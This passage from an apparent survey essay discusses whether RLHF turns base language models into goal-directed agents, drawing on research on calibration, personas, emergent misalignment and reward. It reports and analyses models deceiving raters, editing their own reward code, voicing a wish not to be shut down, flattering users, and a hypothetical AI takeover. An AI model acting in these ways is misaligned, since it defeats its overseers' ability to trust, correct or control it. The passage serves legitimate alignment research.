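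One possible explanation is that a base model treats the request as part of a document, and in many documents a request for a uniform random integer comes before a program's output, while the tuned model answers like a speaker who has to come up with a number. West and Potts collected no human answers, so we know only that people have the same habits, and theirs may not be as strong. One tuned model said 7 most of the time, and the answers from a group of people would surely have varied more.

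### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Log loss encourages this, so a calibrated model's uncertainty is another trace of its training as an imitator.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The average gap between the two was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as large. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same pattern more generally and links it to a shift of probability towards the likelier answers. OpenAI's comparison has no measurement between the stages of post-training, so it can't show whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning widened the gap.

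Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to free-form answers. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 60% of the replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 60%.

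Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even though nobody had trained them to judge the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues derived this from log loss, for cases where the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration. Chain-of-thought reasoning also broke it, because a model that works through a problem before answering can't predict its answer at the outset. This result suggests a larger role for reinforcement learning than the studies of diversity do.

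Poor calibration in this sense partly results from answering well. Suppose a model's evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. A base model that samples the answers in those proportions is calibrated and is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An assistant that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time, but it scores as 100% confident on this measure because its replies all agree. A user asking one question is better off with the assistant, provided its reply mentions the uncertainty. Otherwise the user loses a sign of that uncertainty, because repeated samples no longer disagree.

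## Is the assistant still a character played by a text predictor?

A chat model could give its usual helpful answers for two different reasons. It may still be predicting text, but always on the assumption that a helpful assistant is the author. Or training may have turned it into an agent that chooses words for their results and no longer predicts what any author would write. Hubinger and colleagues called the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and thought it plausible but uncertain. They used "conditioning" in the sense of probability theory, meaning that the trained model's distribution is the base model's distribution given that some statement is true.

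The answer matters for safety work. If the model is a predictor, developers can look for a condition they consider safe and choose a reward that produces it. If it is an agent, changing the condition gives no protection, because the agent will keep optimizing for its objective and may hide this.

### How RLHF could end prediction

Hubinger and colleagues described two ways in which RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. In one, training reuses the base model's machinery for planning, which it must have in order to predict people who make plans. Early in RLHF, the model predicts one particular, very helpful agent. Because it no longer has to predict anyone else, training can remove everything except the planning, which then chooses the model's outputs directly.

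The other way depends on simplicity. A prompt supplies the model's condition as input, whereas RLHF has to store it in the weights. A full description of the right kind of helpful assistant could take up more room there than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what the trainers reward. If training tends to find the simplest network that scores well, regardless of where it starts, it may find a deceptive agent.

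They considered the hypothesis more likely to hold if a network's final form depends heavily on its starting point, because RLHF starts from a predictor. In that case, developers could also preserve the network's ability to predict by mixing ordinary text into RLHF or adding a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues had already done both with InstructGPT, for other reasons. Both accounts rest on reasoning about what training might do, not on experiments.

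The best support for the hypothesis in 2023 was Korbak and Perez's proof that RLHF with a KL penalty approaches a Bayesian update of the starting model. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if this held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They also saw tentative evidence in Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models mostly started with better answers and did not gain much more from RLHF. One would expect this if RLHF only selects among answers the base model can already give, though they acknowledged that other explanations might also account for it.

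Mode collapse counted against the hypothesis. Models trained with reinforcement learning settled on one good answer and ignored others that were equally good, which the Bayesian solution would not do. This suggested that they might depart from prediction in other, more dangerous ways. The objection looks weaker now because supervised training narrowed the range of answers from text-davinci-002 and Olmo 3 without any reinforcement learning, and a weak enough KL penalty produces near-collapse even at the Bayesian optimum. A model that gives a narrow range of answers may therefore still be a predictor.

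### Many conditions fit one reward

Even if RLHF always produces a conditioned predictor, developers need to know what the condition is. Sometimes the reward makes this clear. If a model that predicts camera images gets 1 point when the picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing the reward is the same as conditioning on a cat being present. If people score the images for beauty, the condition could be that the world is more beautiful than usual, that the picture suits this particular rater's taste, or that someone who wants the rater's approval took it.

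Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking people how likely it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Putting $r(x) = \ln p(x)$ into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,p(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is exactly Bayes' rule, and the model is conditioning on one judgement that the output has the property. Suppose two equally common answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being helpful. The trained model gives them in a ratio of 3:2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, as if ten independent judges had all approved, and the better answer gets 98% of the two answers' combined probability. So a weak penalty still produces a Bayesian update, but as if there were far more evidence than anyone collected.

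Failing that, they recommended a reward with upper and lower limits. If scores can differ by at most 1 point, training can change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the limit constrains training very little unless the penalty is fairly strong. The usual reward model, fitted to pairwise comparisons, has no such limits and doesn't correspond to any clear statement about the author.

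The basic ambiguity remains, because a reward for helpfulness fits both a very helpful AI and an AI that pretends to be helpful and never slips during training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar example. A base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to an equally honest Bob when the Olympics come up. Either way, it would give the same answers during training.

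### One author in place of many

Gwern's explanation of mode collapse gives more detail about how conditioning might work inside a model. In his view, GPT-3 always has to infer which of the internet's many authors wrote the text it is given. After RLHF it no longer has to, because every training example comes from the one author that the raters' judgements describe. It is as if each prompt began with a label naming that author. Gwern described this character as a clerk who follows instructions slavishly and equivocates.

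Information theory separates the two kinds of uncertainty in this explanation:

$$H(\text{text}) = I(\text{text};\text{author}) + H(\text{text}\mid\text{author}).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that disappears when one learns who is writing, and the second is what remains. Suppose 70% of requests that begin "Could I have a cup of" are for tea. If each person always orders the same drink, all 0.88 bits of entropy come from not knowing the author, and a model that has settled on one author has none left. If each person asks for tea 70% of the time, all 0.88 bits remain after the model settles on an author.

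Gwern used this to explain why text-davinci-002 still produced fairly even random numbers in a simulated Python session. Python works the same on everyone's computer, so knowing the author doesn't make its output more predictable. But the explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence. The roll of a fair die doesn't depend on who reports it either, yet the same model strongly favoured 6 when a speaker was only reporting a roll.

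His proposed remedy would make a good test. Developers could label each training example with the number of the rater who judged it, then prompt the trained model to answer as a rater whose number was not in the training data. If the model has learned to infer authors, each new number should produce a somewhat different answer, restoring the lost variety.

Gwern called the result an agent, but the mechanism he described is still inference about an author. He suspected that this could change, because a model that only ever has to write as one author no longer needs to infer authors. In his phrase, "The mask becomes the face." This is close to the first of Hubinger and colleagues' two stories.

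Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the assistant as a role in 2023, and Marks and colleagues credit them among the earlier sources of the idea. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum essay, points out how little the role originally contained. Developers wanted something cheerful, helpful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and left the base model to infer what sort of person behaves like that. In the essay's view, most companies other than Anthropic still do this. If so, much of the assistant's character comes from the model's inferences about people.

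### How little tuning seems to change

If the assistant is a role that the base model could already play, post-training shouldn't have to teach it much. Developers got rudimentary assistants out of base models that had no special training for the role. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question and let the model continue the text. A model prompted this way is plainly still a predictor. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt also closed part of the gap between it and InstructGPT.

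Many developers think post-training mainly brings out abilities the model already has. On this view, a base model that has read good and bad code can write either, and post-training makes it write the good kind. Marks and colleagues think nobody understands very well how far this is true, and they cite experiments on both sides. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text. But Donoway and colleagues, also in 2025, found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities their base versions didn't have.

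Measurements inside the networks also suggest that post-training changes them only slightly. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. An autoencoder fitted to a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features belonged only to the post-trained model. These new features tend to concern refusals, false statements, questions about the model's emotions and chat formatting.

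A small change can still be important, however. Researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators made a 14-billion-parameter model broadly malicious by adding a single adjustable direction at each of nine layers, and later at just one layer. If a change this small can replace the assistant's character, we can't judge whether training added a goal by how much it changed the model.

The model's behavior outside a chat is more informative. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing one, the model treated the request as part of a computational notebook and continued with the file's metadata, as a base model might. An agent that had taken over the whole network would presumably still have acted as an assistant. This is one example, though they report that it is typical. It suggests that the assistant was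 still a character the network played, or a mask in Gwern's metaphor.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment that both sides of the argument can use. They fine-tuned chat models on requests for short pieces of code. Each answer in the training data did what the user asked but also contained a security flaw that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One answer suggested old medicine from the bathroom cabinet as a cure for boredom, and another named Nazi leaders as dinner party guests. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and it occurred roughly 5% to 40% of the time, depending on the question.

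The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the training data asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write this answer to this request. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who writes insecure code for a security class is just being helpful. In this account, training makes the assistant more like whoever would produce the training data.

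The training data doesn't have to contain code to have this effect. In a talk called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans described an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it write number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained a model on the sequences without the instructions. The trained model gave malicious answers when questions were in a format similar to the training data.

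Other experiments changed the character in ways that had little to do with good or evil. When researchers trained a model to use bird names from an 1838 book, it began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on about 90 harmless personal facts, all true of Adolf Hitler, in answers that always followed a particular formatting instruction. It then answered as Hitler when given that instruction and as an ordinary assistant otherwise.

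These results look like inference about an author. The bird names are evidence of when the writer lived, and the model's other answers change to match. Further support comes from researchers at OpenAI, who produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for giving wrong answers. A single score per answer carries very little information, so the malicious character can hardly have come from the reward, and the model must already have learned how such a character behaves.

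But someone who thinks training produces agents can also cite the same experiments as evidence. Nobody rewarded the model for wanting power over people, yet narrow training left it with hostile attitudes that it expressed across many subjects. In a person, we would call that character, wherever it came from. On this reading, pretraining supplies the material and post-training turns it into lasting dispositions.

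A third explanation, that fine-tuning merely damaged the earlier safety training and let old behaviour through, is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose, and other kinds of fine-tuning did not produce it.

A small, informal test gives some support to the prediction explanation. An independent researcher did no fine-tuning and only gave Llama 405B, a base model, the text of an internet forum in which one member kept answering requests with insecure code. The model wrote sexist replies for that member 21% of the time, compared with 7% when the code was sound. For a bystander on the same forum the figure was 16%, which was not reliably different from either of the others. So the insecure code may have changed the model's predictions about the whole forum as much as about one member.

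### Was it a prediction?

Defenders of the simulator account argue that the results of many of these experiments were foreseeable. One defender warned in January 2024 that rewarding deceit could bring out a more generally unpleasant character. But most of the predictions came after the results. Betley and colleagues were surprised themselves, as were most of the other researchers they polled.

The character account also rules out very little, because its defenders can find a suitable author, real or fictional, for almost any outcome. One of the models trained on old bird names called itself an AI developed in the nineteenth century. No such writer ever existed, but a defender can reply, perhaps correctly, that base models were trained on steampunk novels, which do contain such machines.

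In an online exchange about the persona selection account, a critic complained that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. A defender replied that if the insecure code had produced no malice, this would not have been strong evidence against the account, but it could never have counted in its favour. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on probabilities that nobody wrote down beforehand. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 30% chance under the account and a 1% chance under the alternatives. Seeing it would favour the account by 30 to 1, while not seeing it would favour the alternatives by only 0.99 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

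The inference may also be simpler than it sounds. Betley and colleagues argued that inferring the malicious intention behind a dataset takes fairly advanced reasoning, and they saw stronger effects in larger models. But later experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice produced the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters. A model that small probably doesn't reason about motives, and may just have learned that bad advice and hostility often occur together.

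### Personas inside the network

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built their general account partly on such results. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see. A Claude model's explanation of why people crave sugar, for example, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The researchers started another Claude model's reply with a remark about a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded that goal. The goal seems to come from what people have written about AI. Hubinger and colleagues saw this danger in training a predictor to act as an AI.

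Besides collecting such anecdotes, researchers can look for personas in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity that control character traits, including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these patterns to a model's activity produces the trait. The patterns also change when a prompt asks for the trait or when training data encourage it, as one would expect if training worked like a very long prompt.

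Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o after it had become misaligned in this way and found that one feature had the most influence. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the model more malicious, and weakening it made the model behave better. In ordinary pretraining text, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. Helpful professionals are close to the assistant's end. The same direction exists in the base models, before any post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Pushing the activity away from the assistant's end made the models stop identifying as AI assistants, and long emotional conversations could also move them that way.

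Together these studies make it very unlikely that post-training builds the assistant from nothing. They are less informative about whether anything besides the assistant affects the output. As Marks and colleagues admit, features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding the familiar parts of a network and missing the rest. A description of a trait can also have different uses, since an author, an actor and a liar all need to represent the character they are presenting.

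Some of OpenAI's models seem to reason about the assistant in this way. In the same research, a reasoning model that had no safety training began its private reasoning about gender roles with "we should respond diplomatically as ChatGPT". After training on insecure code, it considered how to play a "bad boy persona". This shows that the assistant and the character the model is currently writing can be different, though it doesn't prove that an actor exists behind the role, because the reasoning is also generated text.

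Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the network and the assistant. At one end, the network is an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system on which the assistant runs, and all the aims belong to the assistant. In between, they imagine a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would pursue engagement, even though none of its characters had that aim.

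They are uncertain which of these pictures is closest to the truth. They argue that the model's aims might all belong to the assistant character, because pretraining has already built a flexible way to produce goal-seeking behaviour, by simulating people with goals, and training tends to reuse what exists. Post-training also mostly targets behaviour that a human-like character could plausibly show. But they expect heavier post-training to give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop.

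Their explanation of cases where chat models behave unlike a knowledgeable person is less convincing. Chat models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a predictor that is trying to portray the assistant and failing. They may well be right, but if every unlikely act by the assistant counts as a poor performance, behaviour alone can hardly refute their account.

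### One character or several

The persona selection account treats the assistant as a single character. *RL creates split personas* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning splits this character into several. If some training tasks reward cheating, each success teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Other tasks cancel the general lesson, but much of the specific one remains. The model then behaves well in conversation but becomes a different character, with different values and beliefs, in a difficult programming job.

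The post has no new experiments, and its author considers the idea far from proven. A rival explanation is that one character works out in every situation what the grader would like and does that. A commenter who favours this as part of the explanation was unsure whether the persona selection account would have predicted anything different. An Anthropic report quoted in the discussion complicates the question, because a model trained on a wide range of cheating showed none of the usual signs of emergent misalignment, though it paid much more attention to graders.

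Split personas would be compatible with a text predictor that imitates different authors in different settings, but not with the single fixed condition that developers hoped to choose. A safety test in one setting would reveal little about the author the model imitates in another.

### Separating the role from an agent

If a text predictor plays the assistant perfectly in every chat, including its goals, its answers will match those of an agent that really has those goals. More conversation can't tell the two apart, so a useful test has to involve text the assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

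Marks and colleagues ran such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a user message that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, which also swapped heads and tails, it favoured whichever result led to the task Claude prefers. The base model usually stayed near the 50% expected of a fair coin.

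The result rules out the strictest form of the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, since a pure predictor that assumed a helpful assistant only in the assistant's turns would have no reason to bias a user's coin. It doesn't establish that the network has goals, because the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to expect stories in which things go the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of these explanations. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released Claude's base model.

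A variation of the experiment could better distinguish these explanations. In one set of prompts, the coin would decide the model's next task. In another, it would be part of a story about a different machine that finished its task years ago. If traits leak or the model predicts happy endings, the coin should be biased in both sets. An agent that cares about which task it gets has a reason to bias the coin only in the first. The experimenters could then fix the coin at "tails" and see whether the model finds another way to avoid that outcome, such as having the user decide to flip again. Changing the means to reach the same end would be much better evidence of a goal than a biased coin, especially if it happened in many kinds of text with no assistant in them.

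Researchers could also suppress the features inside the network that represent the assistant and its traits, and check that the model no longer writes like the assistant. If the model also loses its preference about the coin, the preference probably belonged to the character. If it still steers towards the same task, something other than the character is causing it to do so.

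## Does preference training turn a text predictor into a goal-directed agent?

Experiments like these look for a goal in a finished model. In 2022 and 2023, the argument that RLHF produces agents started from what the training rewards. Different people supplied different parts of it, and put together it runs as follows:

1. Next-token prediction gives a model no reward for bringing anything about.
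2. RLHF rewards whole answers for their effect on a judge.
3. RLHF therefore favours models that choose text for its results.
4. A model that chooses text for its results may acquire goals of its own.

The claim about prediction comes from janus. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022) that RLHF trains a model to steer text onto paths that people rate highly. Earlier that year, Ajeya Cotra had gone further in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), arguing that much more capable models trained on human feedback would learn to deceive the people rating them and might eventually take over. In January 2023, commenters on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) contrasted "goal agnostic" predictors, which have no preferences about the world, with models that fine-tuning might have given goals.

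### Credit for a whole answer

janus's claim is accurate for pretraining and for instruction tuning on answers written by people. FeedME is a less clear case, because the model outputs in its training text had already passed a test of their effect on labelers.

The lack of a reward for results also does not prove that a predictor has no goals. Christiano argued that we know developers optimize base models for log loss and fine-tuned models for reward, but we don't know what either kind of model is itself optimizing. He was replying to a commenter who complained that nobody knows what a fine-tuned model optimizes, whereas everyone knows that a base model optimizes next-token prediction.

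In RLHF, the score for a whole answer also changes the probability of each token in it, and the formula for the optimum shows how. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ a possible next token. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all the answers that begin with $s$ and continue with $a$ gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big]}.$$

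The fraction compares the scores of answers that continue from $a$ with those of all answers that continue from $s$. A token gains probability if it tends to lead to higher-scoring answers.

Suppose a user shares a poem, and the starting model is equally likely to open by praising it or by objecting that the third line doesn't scan. Praise leads to a pleasant answer worth 1 point. The objection leads half the time to a useful correction worth 2 points and half the time to a list of complaints worth −1. Under the starting model, praise therefore has the better average score, 1 point against 0.5. The objection scores higher only when the correction follows, but at $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives the correction after 95% of objections, so it opens with the objection 59% of the time.

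So in a limited sense, RLHF does train a model to choose words for their results, at least to the extent that training reaches the optimum. Steiner's agent acts in a world of text, not in the real one. In the discussion of his post, he narrowed this further, comparing the agent to the multiplier alone and the starting model to the world it acts on. The agent can change that world only a little, because the KL penalty applies to every change.

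Preference training also scores only what is in the answer, so the score stays the same if the advice later turns out badly for the user.

### Conditioning on a good rating

Steiner preferred a different way of using people's ratings, borrowed from the Decision Transformer. Developers put each text's rating before the text and train the model to predict the labelled texts. They then prompt the model with a high rating and the start of an answer. This procedure doesn't reward the model, which only learns what highly rated text looks like.

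He expected such a model to keep more of the variety in its training data. He also thought it would exploit the raters less if developers asked for a score that people reach fairly regularly rather than the highest possible score. Conditional probability supports the second point, because conditioning on an event with probability $q$ can make any particular answer at most $1/q$ times as likely. If one answer in a million uses a trick for fooling raters, conditioning on the best 1% of answers raises that to at most one in 10,000. RLHF with a weak penalty has no comparable cap unless developers also tightly limit the reward.

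Steiner called his own title hyperbolic. The conditioned model has a harder problem to learn and tends to perform worse, and it exploits raters more as the requested score becomes more extreme. For AI systems that act in the real world, he thought both methods had problems and was unsure which was better. A commenter pointed out that FeedME, the closest thing to conditioning on high ratings that anyone had deployed, had still produced mode collapse, which also counts against his contrast between the two methods.

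Christiano doubted that conditioning avoids the supposed problem, because in both cases the model produces actions that it expects to have certain effects. The poem example supports his view. If the model had learned from texts labelled with their scores, a prompt asking for 2 points would make it open with the objection every time, because only that opening leads to 2 points. A conditioned predictor therefore also picks its first words based on what they lead to. People write even ordinary web text to get something done, so a model that continues it well will imitate how they pursue goals.

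Christiano thought imitating people was safer in one simple way. An imitator won't deliberately do something that its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways of getting reward. But the predictors his critics wanted to use might instead be continuing a document that supposedly came from a future superhuman AI, or working out which action leads to a given outcome. He considered these uses radically less safe than predicting demonstrations that people write in a laboratory. For equally useful models, he thought it was "probably false" that RLHF is the more dangerous method, but he was uncertain, suspected that the differences were small, and wanted experiments to settle the question.

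In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter tried to explain what goal agnosticism would add. The commenter argued that a predictor may write the words of a dangerous character, but its training corrects any bias in its predictions, including a bias that serves some goal. Fine-tuning by reward introduces biases on purpose, and if one happens to take the form of a misaligned agent, the model itself is "fighting you". Christiano said this sounded to him like anthropomorphizing or magical thinking, and asked what a developer could do with the goal-agnostic model but not with the fine-tuned one.

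The commenter answered with a thought experiment about two models that write the same text. Developers trained one with a reward from a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity and estimates whether its output is truthful. They trained the other only to copy the finished text. The probe will probably rate the first model as more truthful, because training has adapted that model's internal activity to score well on the probe. So two models can behave identically while one is much harder to inspect.

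This is a good answer to Christiano's question, but it covers less than the commenter needed. Ordinary RLHF scores only the text, so it puts no direct pressure on the network to mislead a probe. A predictor's neutrality also doesn't extend to what people build from it. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism*, a later defence of the idea, accepts that a character running on a goal-agnostic model will almost certainly have goals, even if the model itself has none.

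Another commenter had a more practical worry. A base model learns prediction from vast amounts of text, whereas RLHF has to teach a model what people want from comparatively few judgements by biased raters, so the model is more likely to learn the wrong thing from RLHF. This argument doesn't depend on whether RLHF turns models into agents.

### From good answers to lasting goals

A model can plan an answer without having a lasting aim. It might open with an objection because a correction usually follows, but have no preference about anything after the answer ends. Training that scores one answer at a time gives it no incentive to develop such preferences. A slightly worse answer that would bring the user back tomorrow still scores lower, because the score doesn't include tomorrow's conversation. Developers can score longer conversations or tasks, but the incentive still stops at the end of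 the scored conversation or task.

A long-term goal could nevertheless survive such training if it didn't lower the model's score, and Cotra's argument depends on this possibility. A model that answers well because good answers serve a long-term goal gets the same score as one that answers equally well without such a goal.

Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards based on human judgement and other measures. Cotra assumed that this training makes Alex a creative planner that understands its own situation very well, including the psychology of its raters. She compared Alex to a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects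 who becomes a partner.

Raters make systematic mistakes, so an answer that only looks good will sometimes score higher than an honest one. Alex can work out when this will happen, and each time it gives such an answer undetected, training strengthens the tendency. Cotra called this "playing the training game". If the company catches Alex cheating and penalizes it, Alex may learn to be honest or to choose more carefully when to cheat. Once many copies of Alex are at work and people can't follow what they do, taking control of the rewards, or of everything else, becomes the better strategy for almost any goal.

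Her conclusion that a takeover is more likely than not depends on three assumptions: companies race ahead without pausing, this kind of training is enough to produce transformative AI, and companies take only basic and obvious safety measures. She thought the second assumption was plausible and adopted the other two to make the argument clear, without believing they were necessarily true.

Cotra knew that very little of this described the chat models of 2022. They had neither the creativity nor the understanding of their situation to play the training game, so she argued in her *Appendices* that she could learn little from experiments on them. She compared the problem to that of aliens who learn that a human spaceship is coming and experiment on mice to find out whether humans will conquer them.

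She described evidence that would make her less confident that powerful models learn whatever scores best. Researchers would show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead because that is easier to learn with the training algorithm used. They would need to make many such predictions in different domains. Her *Appendices* also mention an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a gem in a maze where the gem was always yellow. When later tests offered a choice between yellow objects and gems, it went for the yellow objects. Reward had shaped what the agent pursued, but the agent pursued neither the goal its designers intended nor reward itself.

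### Reward as a cause and as an aim

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, based a general reply on results of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that researchers had misunderstood what reward does. In the algorithms he had in mind, which include PPO, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward.

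Suppose a developer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The button strengthens the computations the robot was using at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button exists, nothing in its training gives it a reason to grab the button, because it has never acted to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about throwing away trash also has a reason to leave the button alone, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it care less about trash.

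Turner answered the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with the reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things. He added that evolution selected for leaving many descendants but did not produce people who care about that above all else.

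He allowed that if the tasks are very varied, reward may be the main thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common, and thinking about reward could then help with all of them. He also wrote that he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

That gap matters for chat models because their pretraining text discusses reward, reinforcement learning and scheming AI systems. A language model may therefore have thoughts about reward before RLHF begins, which training could strengthen, unlike Turner's robot. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking models likelier than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect one to appear unless developers deliberately train for it. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disputed the thesis more broadly and held that reward is the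 target for a wide range of algorithms. One argument for that view is that a simple algorithm such as PPO can produce a network that has learned to plan, and the network could plan for reward even though PPO doesn't.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment, trained a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of trials. This fits Turner's view, but it is limited evidence about more capable models.

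Even if Turner is right, he has shown only that a trained model probably won't have reward as its goal. His robot still has the goal of putting trash in cans, and a robot that rearranges a city to do that is a goal-directed agent. His argument makes the goal harder to predict. Cotra didn't claim to know what Alex would value. When readers questioned her about this, she said her claim was about behaviour, namely that training would favour models that work out how to get the most reward, for whatever reason.

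People disagree about how often that strategy would earn a model more reward. One reader argued that what people like isn't very complicated, that a model can learn it early on, and that the same rules keep working after the model comes to understand its situation, so there would be little pressure to think about reward itself. Cotra disagreed. She thought that in almost every complicated task, a model could do a little better by considering what the raters will believe and being slightly less than forthright. Who is right depends on how often raters prefer some other answer to the honest one, which researchers can measure.

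### What models wrote about being shut down

The main experimental evidence in this debate came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in December 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. Writing good test questions by hand is slow, so they had language models write them and paid people to check the results. Many of the questions asked whether the model would say a given first-person statement. A person who minded being shut down would agree with some of these statements and disagree with others. The researchers tested models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, after different amounts of RLHF.

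With more RLHF, the models more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Larger models also expressed more interest in acquiring resources and in keeping their goals unchanged. In other tests, a user gave a short self-description that revealed their opinions, then asked a question on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that matched the user's opinions.

Several people took the shutdown results as a sign that RLHF was producing deceptive agents. Christiano didn't think this was a reasonable interpretation, and he wrote more generally that the experiments didn't "let us tell what's up with risk". He seems right about deception. A model like Cotra's Alex, which wants to stay in operation and knows that people are testing it, would say it is happy to be shut down. By her argument, we can't tell what a reassuring answer to a questionnaire means, whereas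 a model that openly objects to being shut down is at least not hiding its objection.

A commenter in the January discussion added that plain pretrained models had shown much the same behaviour once they were large enough. This considerably weakens the case against RLHF, because if prediction alone produces the same answers in a bigger model, they can't be unique to training that rewards results.

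Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, suggested in the same exchange that the models were imitating a fairly coherent character. Helpful characters in human writing tend to pursue goals, and so generally prefer to go on existing. He argued that a larger model imitates the character more realistically, including its wish to survive. Another commenter had argued that RLHF makes the problem worse by concentrating the model on such characters. Marks doubted this, because if developers labelled the best outputs "GOOD" and trained a model to predict what follows that label, it would imitate the same useful, purposeful character. The other commenter largely agreed and expected reinforcement learning to have distinct effects only when developers applied it more strongly.

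Marks admitted that his explanation didn't cover agreement with the user. He explained that separately by suggesting that only larger models can infer what the user thinks. He noted that needing a second mechanism made his account less attractive.

To learn whether a model's stated wish predicts its behavior, researchers have to give it a chance to act on the wish without asking about it. The coin experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a step in that direction, but biasing a coin flip in a line of text is a very mild form of action, and the experiment concerned which task comes next, not survival.

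### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. It is the clearest case of raters preferring something other than the honest answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's published preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

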